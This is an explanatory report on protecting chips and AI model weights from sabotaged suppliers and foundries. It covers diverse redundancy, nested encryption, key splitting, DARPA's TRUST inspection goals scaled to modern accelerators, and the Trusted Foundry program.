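In *ResiLogic*, Sheikh, Shoker and colleagues (2024) at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia examined how to put diversity inside a single chip. They trusted the chip's designer but not the foundry or the companies that supply circuit blocks and design tools, and they considered that suppliers and foundries might work together. They studied only integrity, not leaks.

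The proposed design builds three copies of a circuit out of small modules, uses different versions of the modules in different places, and takes a majority vote. The test circuit was a 16-bit adder, with each copy made from four smaller adders. The smaller adder had ten versions, which all did the same arithmetic but used between 20 and 37 logic gates.

The researchers simulated sabotage by forcing points in the circuit to stay at 0 or 1, and checked whether the copies produced the same wrong answer. To represent a compromised supplier, they put the same fault in the same place in every module the copies had in common. They also simulated physical interference with one region of the chip, and the two attacks combined.

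Under the supplier attack, the failure probability was about 0.7 for both a single adder and three identical copies, because every copy had the fault. Building the copies from different modules lowered this to between 0.1 and 0.6, depending on how many modules they shared. The most diverse design also had a failure probability of about 0.1 under the combined attack.

When a physical attack interfered with only one copy, the other two outvoted it, whether or not the copies were diverse. When an attack interfered with part of every copy, voting could not mask the faults, and the result depended on how well the individual modules tolerated them.

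Diversity added little overhead to triplication. Three identical adders took 1,351 gates, and the most diverse design took an average of 1,350. Power use was almost the same, and the delay rose from 65 to 68 nanoseconds. But the comparison starts from a circuit that already has three copies, so an ordinary adder would still need two more.

The low failure figures are partly a result of how the simulations defined the attack. The simulated supplier attack placed faults in shared modules, so it had fewer targets when the copies shared fewer modules. A real supplier might provide several versions of a module and sabotage all of them. A dishonest foundry would not need shared modules, because it would make all three copies and the voter on one chip. The simulations injected faults into the adders but not the voter. Those faults were also always present, which makes them simpler than a trojan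 that waits for a trigger.

The study also shows how a shared tool can accidentally reduce diversity. Design software normally removes gates that do not change a circuit's function, which can include the extra gates that make copies different. In one small example, the circuit had 16 gates and a failure probability of 0.84 with optimization, and 25 gates and a failure probability of 0.74 without it.

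Sheikh and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to AI accelerators, because the grids of multipliers and adders in chips such as Google's TPU consist of many small repeated modules. They tested only the adder, so their results are little help in estimating the overhead of diversity in a full accelerator.

### Mimic defense

Wu Jiangxing, a Chinese engineer, developed mimic defense for equipment such as routers and web servers. He considered a broader threat than hardware trojans, assuming that the hardware and software in any component might contain unknown flaws or backdoors.

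A mimic system has several components that do the same job but differ in processor, operating system or software. It sends each request to a few of them and compares their answers before releasing one. It also changes which components are active and can reset or replace any component that disagrees with the others. This is meant to force an attacker to find a weakness that works on several different components at once, and to remove any foothold before the attacker can use it.

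The main difference from the 777 is that the set of components changes, while the 777's lanes stay in place unless they fail. Rotation limits how long an attacker can stay in control, but it can also give the attacker more chances to gain control. Suppose an attacker has sabotaged three of the nine processors in a pool. A random group of three has a 23% chance of including at least two sabotaged processors, so a group that never changes has a 77% chance of remaining safe. If the system chooses a new random group 20 times, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one group will have a sabotaged majority.

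Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the damage a brief loss of control can do. A web server can often recover from a few wrong answers, but a flight computer might not have time to. Replacing components that lose a vote can also backfire. If two sabotaged components agree on a wrong answer, the system may replace the sound one.

Like other redundant systems, mimic defense requires the operator to run and maintain several versions of everything, and to secure the parts that distribute requests, compare answers and choose components. Organizers in China have tested it by inviting hacking teams to attack it, including at a contest in Nanjing in 2018. Such a contest can provide useful evidence about attacks over a network, but much less about a trojan inserted in a chip at the factory, because the contestants can't tamper with the hardware during manufacturing.

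## Can mixing makers keep secrets as well as catch errors?

Mixing makers can protect a secret if a thief has to compromise every maker to get it. Voting does not provide this protection, because every lane handles the same data and a thief needs only one of them. Engineers have built systems in which a thief must compromise every part, but mainly for cryptographic keys and for data in storage or moving over a network. The weights of an AI model are harder to protect, because an accelerator has to read them to do its arithmetic.

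### Why voting doesn't protect secrets

A lane can leak data while giving correct answers that pass every vote, and outvoting it afterward would not recover the data. Each extra lane is therefore another place where data can leak. Suppose three makers each supply one lane, and each lane independently has a 1% chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97%. If one maker supplied all three lanes and a trojan in the shared design was the only danger, they would leak together, and the chance would be 1%. Using three makers makes a wrong answer less likely but roughly triples the risk of a leak.

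Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues discuss both the 777's flight computers and the mixed-processor designs by Beaumont and colleagues in *A Touch of Evil* (2017). They say that designs like Beaumont's, which simply repeat a computation on different processors, don't protect confidentiality. This is slightly unfair to SAFER PATH, which moves a program between banks so that no processor sees all of the program's data. But each processor still sees its own part unencrypted.

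### Making every part fail

To keep a secret, an engineer should arrange the parts so that it leaks only if all of them fail. One way is to encrypt the data with one maker's product and then encrypt the result with another's. Another is to split a secret number into random shares that add up to it and give each share to a different chip. A thief who is missing even one share learns nothing about the secret.

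If each of k parts has an independent chance p of leaking, the secret gets out with probability pᵏ. But the system usually needs every part to work, so it breaks down more often. The table assumes that each part has a 1% chance of leaking and a separate 1% chance of breaking down.

| Arrangement | Secret leaks | System stops working |
|---|---|---|
| One part | 1% | 1% |
| Three lanes with majority voting | 2.97% | 0.03% |
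| Two nested layers of encryption | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Secret split three ways, all shares needed | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

Shared weaknesses matter even more here than in voting. If 1% of each part's leaks came from a cause that affected every part, the risk would double to 0.02% for two layers and rise about a hundredfold, to 0.01%, for the three-way split.

### Two layers of commercial encryption

The US National Security Agency (NSA) uses nested encryption in its Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) program. The program lets government agencies protect classified data with commercial products instead of equipment built to government designs. NSA policy requires agencies to consider it first, partly so that they can use the latest commercial hardware sooner.

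NSA publishes reference designs, called capability packages, for several uses. In the package for connecting two sites, one gateway encrypts the data and a second encrypts it again before sending it over an untrusted network. Gateways at the other site remove the two layers in reverse order. The package for stored data also requires two layers, which can be encryption built into a drive and encryption software on the computer.

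A single layer should be enough if it works correctly. Curtiss-Wright's *What is Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC)?*, a guide from a company that sells CSfC equipment, explains that the second layer covers failures in the first, which could come from a configuration mistake, an operator's error or a flaw that an attacker exploits.

#### What counts as independent

NSA accepts two layers as independent if they come from different manufacturers. It originally required this, but now one manufacturer can supply both if it shows that the products are sufficiently separate. The manufacturer must document the products' similarities and differences, including those in their cryptographic hardware, software code, cryptographic libraries and development teams. The code must differ significantly, and the manufacturer must explain how it keeps the supply-chain risk no greater than it would be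 with two manufacturers.

Cigent is one company using this option. In its *Software Full Drive Encryption Data Sheet* (2025), it says that its software and hardware encryption use separate cryptographic libraries, so it can provide both layers for stored data. NSA asks about more than separate libraries, and a sales document is weak evidence for the rest.

Two different manufacturers might still buy chips from the same foundry or use the same open-source library. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug in one such library, OpenSSL, exposed products from many companies at once. In its published rules, NSA asks for a detailed comparison when one manufacturer supplies both layers, but accepts different manufacturers as sufficient evidence of independence. Checking company names is easier, but a detailed comparison is a better test of whether the layers would fail together.

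#### Registering a system

An agency must register each CSfC system that protects classified data:

1. The agency chooses a capability package, tells NSA about its plans and gets a registration number.
2. It selects products from NSA's approved list. A laboratory must already have tested each product against published security requirements.
3. It builds and tests the system, often with help from a contractor that NSA has vetted. The agency's own authorizing official signs a checklist confirming that the system follows the package.
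4. It sends NSA the checklist, network diagrams, test results and other documents. If the system complies, NSA sends a letter registering it, normally for one year.

When the agency renews the registration, the system has to meet the latest version of the package. NSA's Deputy National Manager for National Security Systems accepts the risk in the published design, and the agency's official must make sure that the real system matches it.

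#### The 2026 versions

NSA's *Capability Packages* lists versions dated March 2026 for site-to-site connections, mobile devices, campus Wi-Fi and stored data. The mobile and campus Wi-Fi packages and a separate annex on managing keys add quantum-resistant algorithms from CNSA 2.0, a government-approved set. NSA classes these as "objective" requirements, meaning they improve on the current minimum and may replace it in a later version.

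The change addresses a weakness that using two manufacturers doesn't remove. Both layers use algorithms from the same approved set, and they typically rely on public-key methods to set up their keys. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the older public-key methods in both layers, whoever made the products. Agencies can avoid public-key setup by distributing secret keys in advance. According to slides by Stern (2026), a 2025 policy update deprecated the older algorithms, CNSA 1.0, and set timelines for replacing them.

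#### What the two layers protect against

A sabotaged outer gateway in a site-to-site connection has nothing readable to leak, because it handles only data that the inner gateway has already encrypted. A sabotaged inner gateway is more dangerous because it handles the original data. But the outer gateway encrypts everything the inner one sends, so the thief also needs a way around that encryption, such as varying the timing of the inner gateway's messages or having it give off a radio signal.

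The layers don't protect data at either end of the connection. In NSA's mobile design, both layers end on the user's device, so a trojan in that device's processor could read everything the user reads. The package for stored data protects that data only while the device is off or nobody has logged in. An attacker can also cut the connection by disabling either layer.

The security that the second layer adds in practice is hard to judge. NSA's risk assessments for each package are classified, and the public documents don't show how often one layer has stopped an attack that got through the other.

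### A key that no chip holds

Mavroudis and colleagues built Myst, a hardware security module that splits cryptographic keys among chips from different manufacturers. Hardware security modules store keys and use them to decrypt messages or sign documents. Banks use them, and a thief who copies a key from one can read the owner's messages or forge the owner's signature.

Myst has 120 smartcard chips on one circuit board, in 40 groups of three. The three chips in each group come from different manufacturers. Each chip generates its own random share of the private key. The full private key is the sum of the shares, but no chip ever adds them up, so the key never exists in one place.

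A simplified example shows how the chips can still decrypt a message. Suppose their shares of the private key are 2, 5 and 9, which add up to 16. The sender picks a random number, 3, and hides the message, 100, by adding 3 × 16, or 48. The sender then transmits 148 and the 3.

1. Each chip multiplies 3 by its own share, giving 6, 15 and 27.
2. The computer that requested the decryption adds these results to get 48.
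3. It subtracts 48 from 148 and recovers the message, 100.

With ordinary numbers, anyone could divide 6 by 3 to find the first chip's share. Myst instead multiplies points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying is easy but reversing it is infeasible with current computers. This also lets the sender encrypt a message with a public key, without knowing the private one.

The chips also need protection from one another when they create a key. Each publishes a value calculated from its share, and these values add up to the public key. A malicious chip could wait to see the other two values and then choose its own so that the total matched a public key whose private key it already knew. To prevent this, each chip first sends a fingerprint of its value and reveals the value only after receiving the other fingerprints. By then, no chip can change its value without the others noticing.

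#### Speed and cost

A decryption took 119 milliseconds and a signature 517 milliseconds. Using up to ten chips in a group instead of one added less than 1% to the time, because the chips work in parallel. The signature time excludes a 169-millisecond preparation step that Myst can do in advance. With all 40 groups working, the board performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second.

The 1% figure measures delay and leaves out the extra hardware. If 120 chips each held a whole key and worked separately, they could perform about 1,000 decryptions per second at the same speed. Splitting keys three ways therefore uses up about two-thirds of the board's capacity, much like running three voting lanes.

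#### What Myst assumes

The key stays secret if at least one of the three chips in its group is honest. Even if all three were sabotaged, it would stay secret as long as the attackers didn't combine their shares. Mavroudis and colleagues rely on the manufacturers having separate supply chains, and point out that several smartcard makers own their factories. Their design also relies on trusting the person who sets up the system and the software that runs on every chip. An error in that software could affect all three chips, just as a bug in the 777's single program could affect all nine lanes.

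They give the probability that a group is secure as 1 − pᵏ, but they did not measure p and acknowledge that companies buying finished chips can't easily estimate it. Their experiments show that the design is fast enough to use, but the security claim depends on mathematical proofs and the assumption that the supply chains are separate.

Myst protects keys better than it protects messages. The computer that requests a decryption receives the result, so an attacker who takes over that computer can have messages decrypted. The attacker can also have documents signed. But the attacker can't copy the key, and loses these abilities once the owner regains control.

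A single sabotaged chip can also stop its group from working. Having 40 groups helps when individual chips wear out, but not when a manufacturer is dishonest, because every group contains one of its chips. Mavroudis and colleagues accepted this because a chip that shuts down is easier to notice and replace than one that secretly leaks. Other methods of splitting a key require only two of the three shares. With the 1% figures from the table, the risks of a leak and a breakdown would then each be 0.03%.

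### Why model weights are harder to hide

Nested encryption works for stored or moving data because no device along the way has to calculate with it. Key splitting works because each chip can do its part of a decryption separately, and adding the results gives the right answer. But an accelerator has to do a long series of calculations with the weights, and most of them can't be divided up so easily.

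Several chips can split the work of multiplying a weight by an input. If the weight is 16 and the input is 3, three chips holding 2, 5 and 9 can each multiply their number by 3, and the results add up to 48, as in the decryption example. But a neural network follows its multiplications with other functions, and splitting these the same way can give the wrong result. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two chips hold 5 and −3, which add up to 2. The function should leave the 2 unchanged, but if each chip applies it separately, they get 5 and 0, which add up to 5.

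Chips can compute the right answer by exchanging disguised messages, a technique called secure multiparty computation. They would have to do this at every such step, which takes far more communication than ordinary training. They would also have to hide the inputs and results of each multiplication, because a chip that saw enough of both could work out the weights.

A large model is already spread over many accelerators, so each chip may hold only a small part of it. Each chip can read its part of the weights, so this differs from splitting a key. If the chips share a design that contains a trojan, they can leak all the parts. Assigning different parts of the model to different makers would keep any one maker from getting the whole model, but each could still steal its own part.

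Some accelerators can also keep data encrypted until it reaches the chip, which protects it from people who run the data center. The chip still decrypts the weights before using them, so encryption doesn't help if the chip itself is sabotaged.

#### The speed of computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the problem in principle. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key, so an untrusted chip could run a model without being able to read it. One difficulty is calculating the functions between the multiplications. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* that current methods struggle to do this both efficiently and precisely.

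Another difficulty is the size of the encrypted data. *Cachemir* (2026) describes a system that runs language models on encrypted data and packs 32,768 numbers into each encrypted block. A block can take up to about 29 megabytes, roughly 440 times as much as the same numbers in an ordinary 16-bit format. *Cerium* (2025) describes a system that spreads the work over several GPUs to handle terabytes of data.

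Systems of this generation take on the order of 100 seconds to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards. Without encryption, a single GPU can produce dozens of tokens per second from the same model, so encryption makes it thousands of times slower. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take more than a day.

Even these figures are for an easier task than hiding the weights, because such systems are mainly meant to hide a customer's prompt from the company running the model and usually leave the weights unencrypted. Encrypting the weights too would slow the multiplications, and training would also require calculating gradients and updating the weights at every step.

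For now, a company training a large model has to let its accelerators read the weights. It can still limit what a sabotaged chip can send out of the cluster, or try to find trojans in chips before installing them.

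## What did DARPA's TRUST program measure, and how far would its tests stretch?

DARPA's TRUST program measured how often an inspection method found the altered transistors in a chip and how often it falsely flagged unaltered ones. Its published goals covered chips with up to 50 million transistors, whereas a large AI accelerator has about 200 billion. If an inspector only just met the program's first-phase goals on a chip that size, the inspection would take about a billion hours and produce about 200 million false alarms.

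### The warning of 2005

In February 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the military's supply of advanced chips. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors*, the board warned that the shift of chip manufacturing overseas could expose the most critical military chips to sabotage. It was especially alarmed that no existing test could detect a sabotaged chip.

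The military had little influence over the chip industry by then. Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* reports that the military was the US chip industry's biggest customer in the 1960s and 1970s, but later accounted for less than 1% of demand. The Trusted Foundry program gave the military access to vetted factories, but most of its chips came from elsewhere.

The board doubted that inspection could solve the problem. *Spies, military looking for hacker-, backdoor-proof circuits* quotes its view that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication." Dean Collins, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran TRUST, repeated this in his slides, *DARPA "TRUST in IC's" Effort* (2007). He also warned that nobody could rely on reverse engineering (taking a chip apart to work out its circuit) to find unwanted changes. Some companies could already take a chip apart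 and identify exactly what was in it, but Collins told Defense One that this could take six months. DARPA wanted to do it much faster and to measure how well it worked.

### Three tasks

Collins (2008), in *Trust in Integrated Circuits*, divides the program into three tasks:

- **Chip design.** A chip designer uses software and ready-made circuit blocks from other companies, and any of them could add something unwanted. Collins thought this was perhaps the hardest task. Design tools check that a chip does everything in its specification, but they generally don't check that it does nothing else.
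- **Manufacture in an untrusted foundry.** The customer trusts the design and has to find out whether the finished chip matches it.
- **Reprogrammable chips.** An FPGA takes its circuit from a configuration file, called a bitstream, after it leaves the factory. The customer has to check that the file describes the intended circuit, that it loaded correctly and that nobody changed it later. In 2008 there was no way to check a bitstream without relying on the FPGA's vendor.

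DARPA gave the testing to three government teams. MIT Lincoln Laboratory led the red team, which acted as the attacker. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) produced the test articles, a common set of chips and software that all the contractors examined. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory worked out how to score the results. Raytheon led the main group of contractors, which included BAE Systems and the design-software company Cadence. ISI also belonged to the group developing X-ray inspection, so the testers and contractors were not fully separate.

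According to *are chip makers building electronic trapdoors in key military hardware*, an online copy of a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, three contractors received four identical chips in the first trial. The chips contained malicious circuits, but the contractors did not know what kind.

### Why any change counts

In *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits*, Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale (2008) of Johns Hopkins assume an adversary with a nation-state's resources who can already get into the design process or the factory. They therefore ask only whether an inspector would notice a change the adversary made. They also reject a supplier's good record as evidence and say every design needs its own check, because an adversary may leave many designs alone and wait for one that is worth the risk.

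DARPA's program page, *TRUST*, explains that an inspector should look for any change to the chip, not for a trojan specifically. The inspector then doesn't have to guess what a trojan does or when it will act. One of Collins's examples is a small circuit that compares passing data with a preset value and flips a control signal when they match. If the value is 64 bits long, a tester trying a billion random values per second would need almost 600 years, on average, to trigger it. But the extra transistors are always there, so an inspector can find them by comparing the chip with its design, without triggering the circuit.

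Foundries also make harmless changes, such as adding small pieces of metal to a layer, or cutting holes in wide wires, so that polishing leaves the surface flat. Wilt and colleagues say the comparison must ignore these expected differences. An inspector who ignores too much could miss a trojan disguised as one of them.

TRUST scored each method on the share of altered transistors it found and the share of unaltered transistors it wrongly flagged. Collins illustrated the need for both with an adder circuit of 2,048 transistors, two of them altered, on a chip with a million transistors. A test that examines individual transistors might find one of the two and wrongly flag four others, for a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 4 per million. A test that reports only that the adder is broken flags all 2,048 transistors, so its detection rate is 100%, but its false-alarm rate is 2,046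 per million and it does not show which part of the adder to examine.

### Taking a chip apart

A chip is a stack of thin layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wiring above. To check one from an untrusted foundry, an inspector works through it roughly as follows:

1. Remove the packaging to expose the bare chip.
2. Uncover and photograph each layer. In one of the methods TRUST used, a beam of ions cuts away material while an electron microscope photographs the surface underneath.
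3. Join the images, and use pattern-recognition software to identify the transistors, the wires and the vertical connections between layers.
4. Trace the connections to rebuild the circuit as a netlist, which is a list of components and the connections between them.
5. Compare the result with the trusted design, set aside the foundry's expected changes, and report every other difference.

Collins expected this to be difficult for chips with nine or more layers and features of 90 nanometers or smaller. DARPA also limited contractors to taking apart one copy of each chip, so an inspector who damaged a layer could not try again on another copy. X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but in 2007 Collins wrote that judging how well such methods work was still an unsolved problem.

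### Comparing design tools

Inspectors need other methods for the design task because there is no finished chip to photograph. One is Boolean equivalence checking, which can prove whether a netlist gives the same outputs as the designer's original code for every possible input.

The design software is also a possible source of trojans. Collins notes that these tools contain many millions of lines of proprietary code, change constantly and sometimes have to contact the vendor to work. He suggests running tools from different vendors and looking for significant differences in their results. This is dissimilar redundancy within an inspection program, similar to the 777's use of three compilers.

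Two uncompromised tools can build the same adder in different ways, so a difference between their netlists does not prove sabotage. The inspector needs more software to check whether the two circuits do the same thing. If the designer gives both tools the same sabotaged circuit block, both will probably include the trojan, and their results will agree.

Inspectors can also combine methods, such as X-ray and electron-microscope imaging. But two methods may miss the same altered transistors, much as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Wilt and colleagues therefore recommend a statistical model that accounts for the overlap.

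### The Phase I targets

The goals for TRUST's first phase were the same for all three tasks, except for the detection rate. A contractor had to examine a chip with 100,000 transistors within 480 hours of human and machine time and wrongly flag no more than one in 1,000 unaltered transistors. It also had to detect 90% of the altered transistors in the foundry and FPGA tasks, and 80% in the design task.

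A contractor could meet the detection goal by luck if the test chip had only a few altered transistors. With five, a method that detects 80% of them on average would find all five about a third of the time. Wilt and colleagues therefore calculated how many transistors a contractor must find to show, with 90% confidence, that its true detection rate is at least 90%. If it finds all M altered transistors, their formula puts the lower limit on the rate at

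0.1^(1/(M + 1))

For M = 20 altered transistors this is 89.6%, and for M = 21 it is 90.1%. A test chip therefore needs at least 21 altered transistors, and with exactly 21 the contractor has to find every one. With 1,000, the contractor can miss 87 and still make the same claim.

The false-alarm limit works in a similar way. One false alarm per 1,000 transistors would mean 100 on a chip with 100,000 transistors, but the contractor can have at most 87 to show with 90% confidence that its true rate is below the limit. A method that can only judge a whole chip gives one result per chip, so it would need about 2,300 clean chips to show the same thing.

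These calculations treat every transistor as an independent trial. But a trojan's transistors may sit close together, where one bad image could hide them all. Finding 21 neighboring transistors is also weaker evidence than finding 21 scattered across the chip. Collins listed the independence of these measurements among TRUST's main technical problems.

### Scaling up to an accelerator

Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, so 2 × 10¹¹ is a reasonable size for a current accelerator. That is two million times the size of the Phase I test chip. If time and false alarms grow in proportion to size:

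- false alarms = 2 × 10¹¹ × 0.001 = 200 million
- time = 2 million × 480 hours = 960 million hours, or about 110,000 years

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of what an inspection would take today, because the later phases had stricter goals, tools have improved since, and many machines can share the work. The table repeats the calculation with the goals that Tatum (2015) lists for each phase in *Exploration of Digital Circuits and Transistor-Level Testing in the DARPA TRUST Program*.

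| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the test chip | 100,000 | 1 million | 50 million |
| Time allowed (hours) | 480 | 240 | 120 |
| Altered transistors detected | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Sound transistors wrongly flagged | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| *Scaled to 200 billion transistors:* false alarms | 200 million | 20 million | 200,000 |
| *Scaled to 200 billion transistors:* hours | 960 million | 48 million | 480,000 |

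At the Phase III rate, one inspection would take 55 years of continuous work, or 200 days if 100 sets of equipment shared it. That would be expensive but not absurd for a government. The calculation assumes that the equipment works as well on an accelerator's much smaller features.

A large trojan would be easier to find than the number of false alarms suggests. If false alarms fall at random, a group of 20 neighboring transistors will rarely contain even one at the Phase I rate, so a 20-transistor trojan with most of its transistors flagged would stand out. Very small changes are harder to find. About 200,000 pairs of neighbors would both raise false alarms by chance, which could easily conceal a trojan made of two altered transistors. In practice, false alarms may also cluster, for example where the inspector has damaged a layer.

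### What the later phases achieved

It is unclear whether TRUST met its goals. Defense Industry Daily lists Raytheon's contracts for all three phases, worth $11.9 million, $10.7 million and $10.7 million, with the last due to end in February 2011. DARPA called its Phase I goals "go/no-go" milestones, so the decision to continue suggests it was satisfied with at least some of the early work. But neither the contract notices nor DARPA's page about the program gives detection rates.

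The figures in the table are almost certainly goals, although Tatum, an Air Force officer who wrote his master's thesis on TRUST, presents them as results of a test on Collins's adder. The Phase I figures match the design task in the paper by Wilt and colleagues, and the adder has 2,048 transistors, far fewer than any chip size in the table. Collins also showed the adder in March 2007, months before the first contracts, so it was probably an illustration and not an experiment. If 80% was the goal for the design task only, the later goals for the other two tasks may have differed from those in the table.

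In his thesis, Tatum criticizes TRUST for checking circuits only at the level of logic gates and recommends checking individual transistors, though Wilt and colleagues had already set the program's goals at the level of transistors and wires. Tatum's own experiments tested single gates in an old 0.6-micrometer technology, using a standard Cadence tool that compares a circuit diagram with a layout. A planned test on larger circuits failed because the software lacked the right library.

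His results do show how a comparison of netlists can go wrong. The tool reported a mismatch between two identical circuits when he renamed an output from Y to Z, and between two circuits that did the same job with different arrangements of transistors. However, making a wire longer or wider did not change the netlist, and the tool discarded the unwanted electrical effects of the wiring before comparing the circuits. An attacker could exploit this by altering a wire so that a signal arrives late or the chip wears out early, without changing any connections. To catch this, an inspector would have to compare the shapes of the wires as well as the connections.

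DARPA's next program, Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS), began with a call for proposals in September 2010. It aimed to determine a chip's function by examining the chip itself, to establish "unambiguously" whether anyone had maliciously modified it, and to predict how long it would last. Determining a chip's function would help buyers of commercial chips, who usually have no trusted design to compare them with. ISI received contracts worth $6.6 million and $8.4 million to supply test designs. It expected to deliver about ten in three years, according to USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011). These announcements don't include results for the inspection methods.

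### Splitting a chip between two factories

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, disagreed with the Defense Science Board's view that nobody can add trust after manufacture, and asked for ways to check finished chips. It also funded work on a method for making sabotage harder during manufacture. ISI's *A sampling of current and former R&D projects and federal agency sponsors* describes IARPA's TIC program as a strategy for making secure chips at advanced foreign factories by splitting the manufacturing.

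In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and the finest wiring, and a trusted factory adds the remaining wiring layers. The advanced foundry never receives the complete design, so a dishonest engineer there has trouble telling which transistors handle a secret key.

This makes a targeted trojan harder to build, but the engineer can still damage transistors at random. Design software tends to put connected components close together, so the engineer can also guess some of the missing wires. The customer needs a trusted factory that can line up its wiring precisely with another company's unfinished chips, which is difficult when the features are small.

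### A contest between defenders and attackers

A designer could also try to leave no room for a trojan. Chip layouts usually have gaps between components, where someone at the foundry could add circuits. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues tested this defense in a contest that began in October 2022 and published the results in 2024 in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*.

Fourteen teams registered, and the four that reached the final had 23 designers in total. They defended simulated layouts of six circuits for encryption and related tasks, in a 7-nanometer technology that universities use for research. The largest had about 264,000 cells, which are standard building blocks of a few transistors each. The teams shrank the layouts, filled some gaps with working components and moved other components to break up the remaining space. The rules banned inert filler because an attacker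 can delete it.

The red team of three experts made 36 trojans that leaked data, corrupted results or wasted power. They inserted them with the kind of software engineers use for late changes to a design. The trojans increased the number of cells in a circuit by less than 0.5%.

The defenses made the attacks harder but did not stop them. One team removed every gap of 20 or more adjacent free positions from one circuit, and the red team's software still inserted a trojan there without breaking a manufacturing rule. After the contest, the red team improved its software and tried again, making 108 attempts on the layouts of the three best teams. The improved software produced 18 altered layouts with no errors, up from one with the original version. Knechtel and colleagues estimate that if an engineer also fixed errors by hand, about 45% of the original attempts and 84% of the improved ones would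 have succeeded.

The 84% partly depends on their judgment about which errors an engineer could fix. It also favors the attackers, because the defenders had no chance to respond to the new software. The organizers told the red team which parts of each circuit held sensitive data, so it did not have to work that out from the layout. The contest is good evidence that a crowded layout will not keep a trojan out. It does not show that the trojan would go unnoticed, because nobody manufactured the chips or tested whether an inspector would find the trojans in them.

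### What inspectors can check now

Inspection is most advanced for chip designs that nobody has manufactured yet. Researchers at North Dakota State University used mathematical proofs to check 28 designs and found all the hidden trojans, according to NDSU (2026), the university's news release. If each design counts as one trial, the formula that Wilt and colleagues used supports a detection rate of at least 92% with 90% confidence, but only for trojans like those tested. A foundry could still add a trojan after the check. IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge*, a contest in May 2026, invited teams to insert and find trojans using language models, but only in small benchmark circuits.

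Finished chips are harder to check. Knechtel and colleagues write that physical inspection can find added circuits, citing work on chips with features as small as 28 nanometers, but that inspection gets harder with each advance in manufacturing. Current accelerators use processes several generations newer. Detecting a trojan through side effects such as power use is also harder on these chips, because natural variation between copies can hide the trojan's effect. Some methods need a chip known to be clean, which a buyer who distrusts the foundry may not have.

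The published TRUST goals and the 2024 contest fall far short of showing that anyone can check every transistor in a leading accelerator. Even the Phase III test chip would have had only one four-thousandth as many transistors as such an accelerator.

A buyer also needs the trusted design. Nvidia could compare chips from TSMC with its own layout files, but a company that buys accelerators from Nvidia does not have those files. If someone had put a trojan in Nvidia's design, the chip would still match the files. The buyer would then have to work out what the whole circuit does, and the National Academies warn that microprocessors are so complex that hidden functions are extremely difficult to detect.

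Destructive inspection also checks only the chip the inspector takes apart. If the foundry altered the masks, the stencils that print each layer, every chip made from them has the change, and examining one could be enough. But if an attacker tampered with 100 of the 16,000 accelerators in a cluster, taking apart ten at random would give only a 6% chance of including an altered one. For a 90% chance, the buyer would have to destroy about 365 accelerators and inspect each one completely.

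## What did the Trusted Foundry program assure, and what has joined it?

The Trusted Foundry program mainly kept classified chip designs away from people without clearance, and it guaranteed the Pentagon a factory that would accept its small orders. It relied on vetted people and ordinary commercial quality control to keep the chips free of tampering. The Pentagon has since added a method in which reviewers examine data from a chip's design and manufacture. None of the factories the Pentagon is publicly known to have accredited can make frontier accelerators, the most advanced chips for training AI.

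### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

The program began in 2004, when the government arranged for IBM to make military chips at its American factories. Sources that give later dates describe other events. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) gives 2006 as the start of the Trusted Access Program Office, which arranges contracts between government customers and chipmakers. Coleman's *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (2023) traces the program to 2014, when IBM agreed to sell its chip business to GlobalFoundries, but the program already existed and the sale changed who ran its factories.

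The latest contract supports the earlier date. Munoz, in *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal*, calls it the third between the Pentagon and GlobalFoundries, after two ten-year contracts. Those two would have begun 20 years before September 2023, in 2003. That is close to 2004 and several years before GlobalFoundries existed, so the first contract must have been IBM's.

The sale also exposed a weakness in controlling the source of chips, because the source can change owners. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business, and the Pentagon's vetted supplier became a company owned mainly by an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The Pentagon kept the arrangement and in September 2023 signed the current contract, worth up to $3.1 billion over ten years. GlobalFoundries received $17.3 million up front. Even the full $3.1 billion would average $310 million a year, which is little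 in an industry where one advanced factory costs many billions.

### What accreditation involves

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits the suppliers. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* lists services that include design, mask-making, manufacturing, packaging and testing, so a chip can pass through several accredited companies. DMEA defines trust as confidence gained by assessing the integrity of the people and processes involved. It expects suppliers to prevent tampering and reverse engineering, protect against supply interruptions, and maintain a chain of custody.

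A chain of custody is a record of who held the design files, masks, wafers and finished chips at every step. If a factory sends 25 wafers to a packaging company and only 24 arrive, the record shows who was responsible for the missing wafer, which might carry hundreds of copies of a secret design. The record also narrows down who could have altered a chip, but it cannot show that someone authorized to handle the chip did not alter it.

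For a classified chip, engineers would do the design work on a classified network, staff with security clearances would oversee the handling of masks and wafers, and packaging would take place in a protected room. Coleman says the factory can make military and commercial chips on the same production line if it controls access to the classified information.

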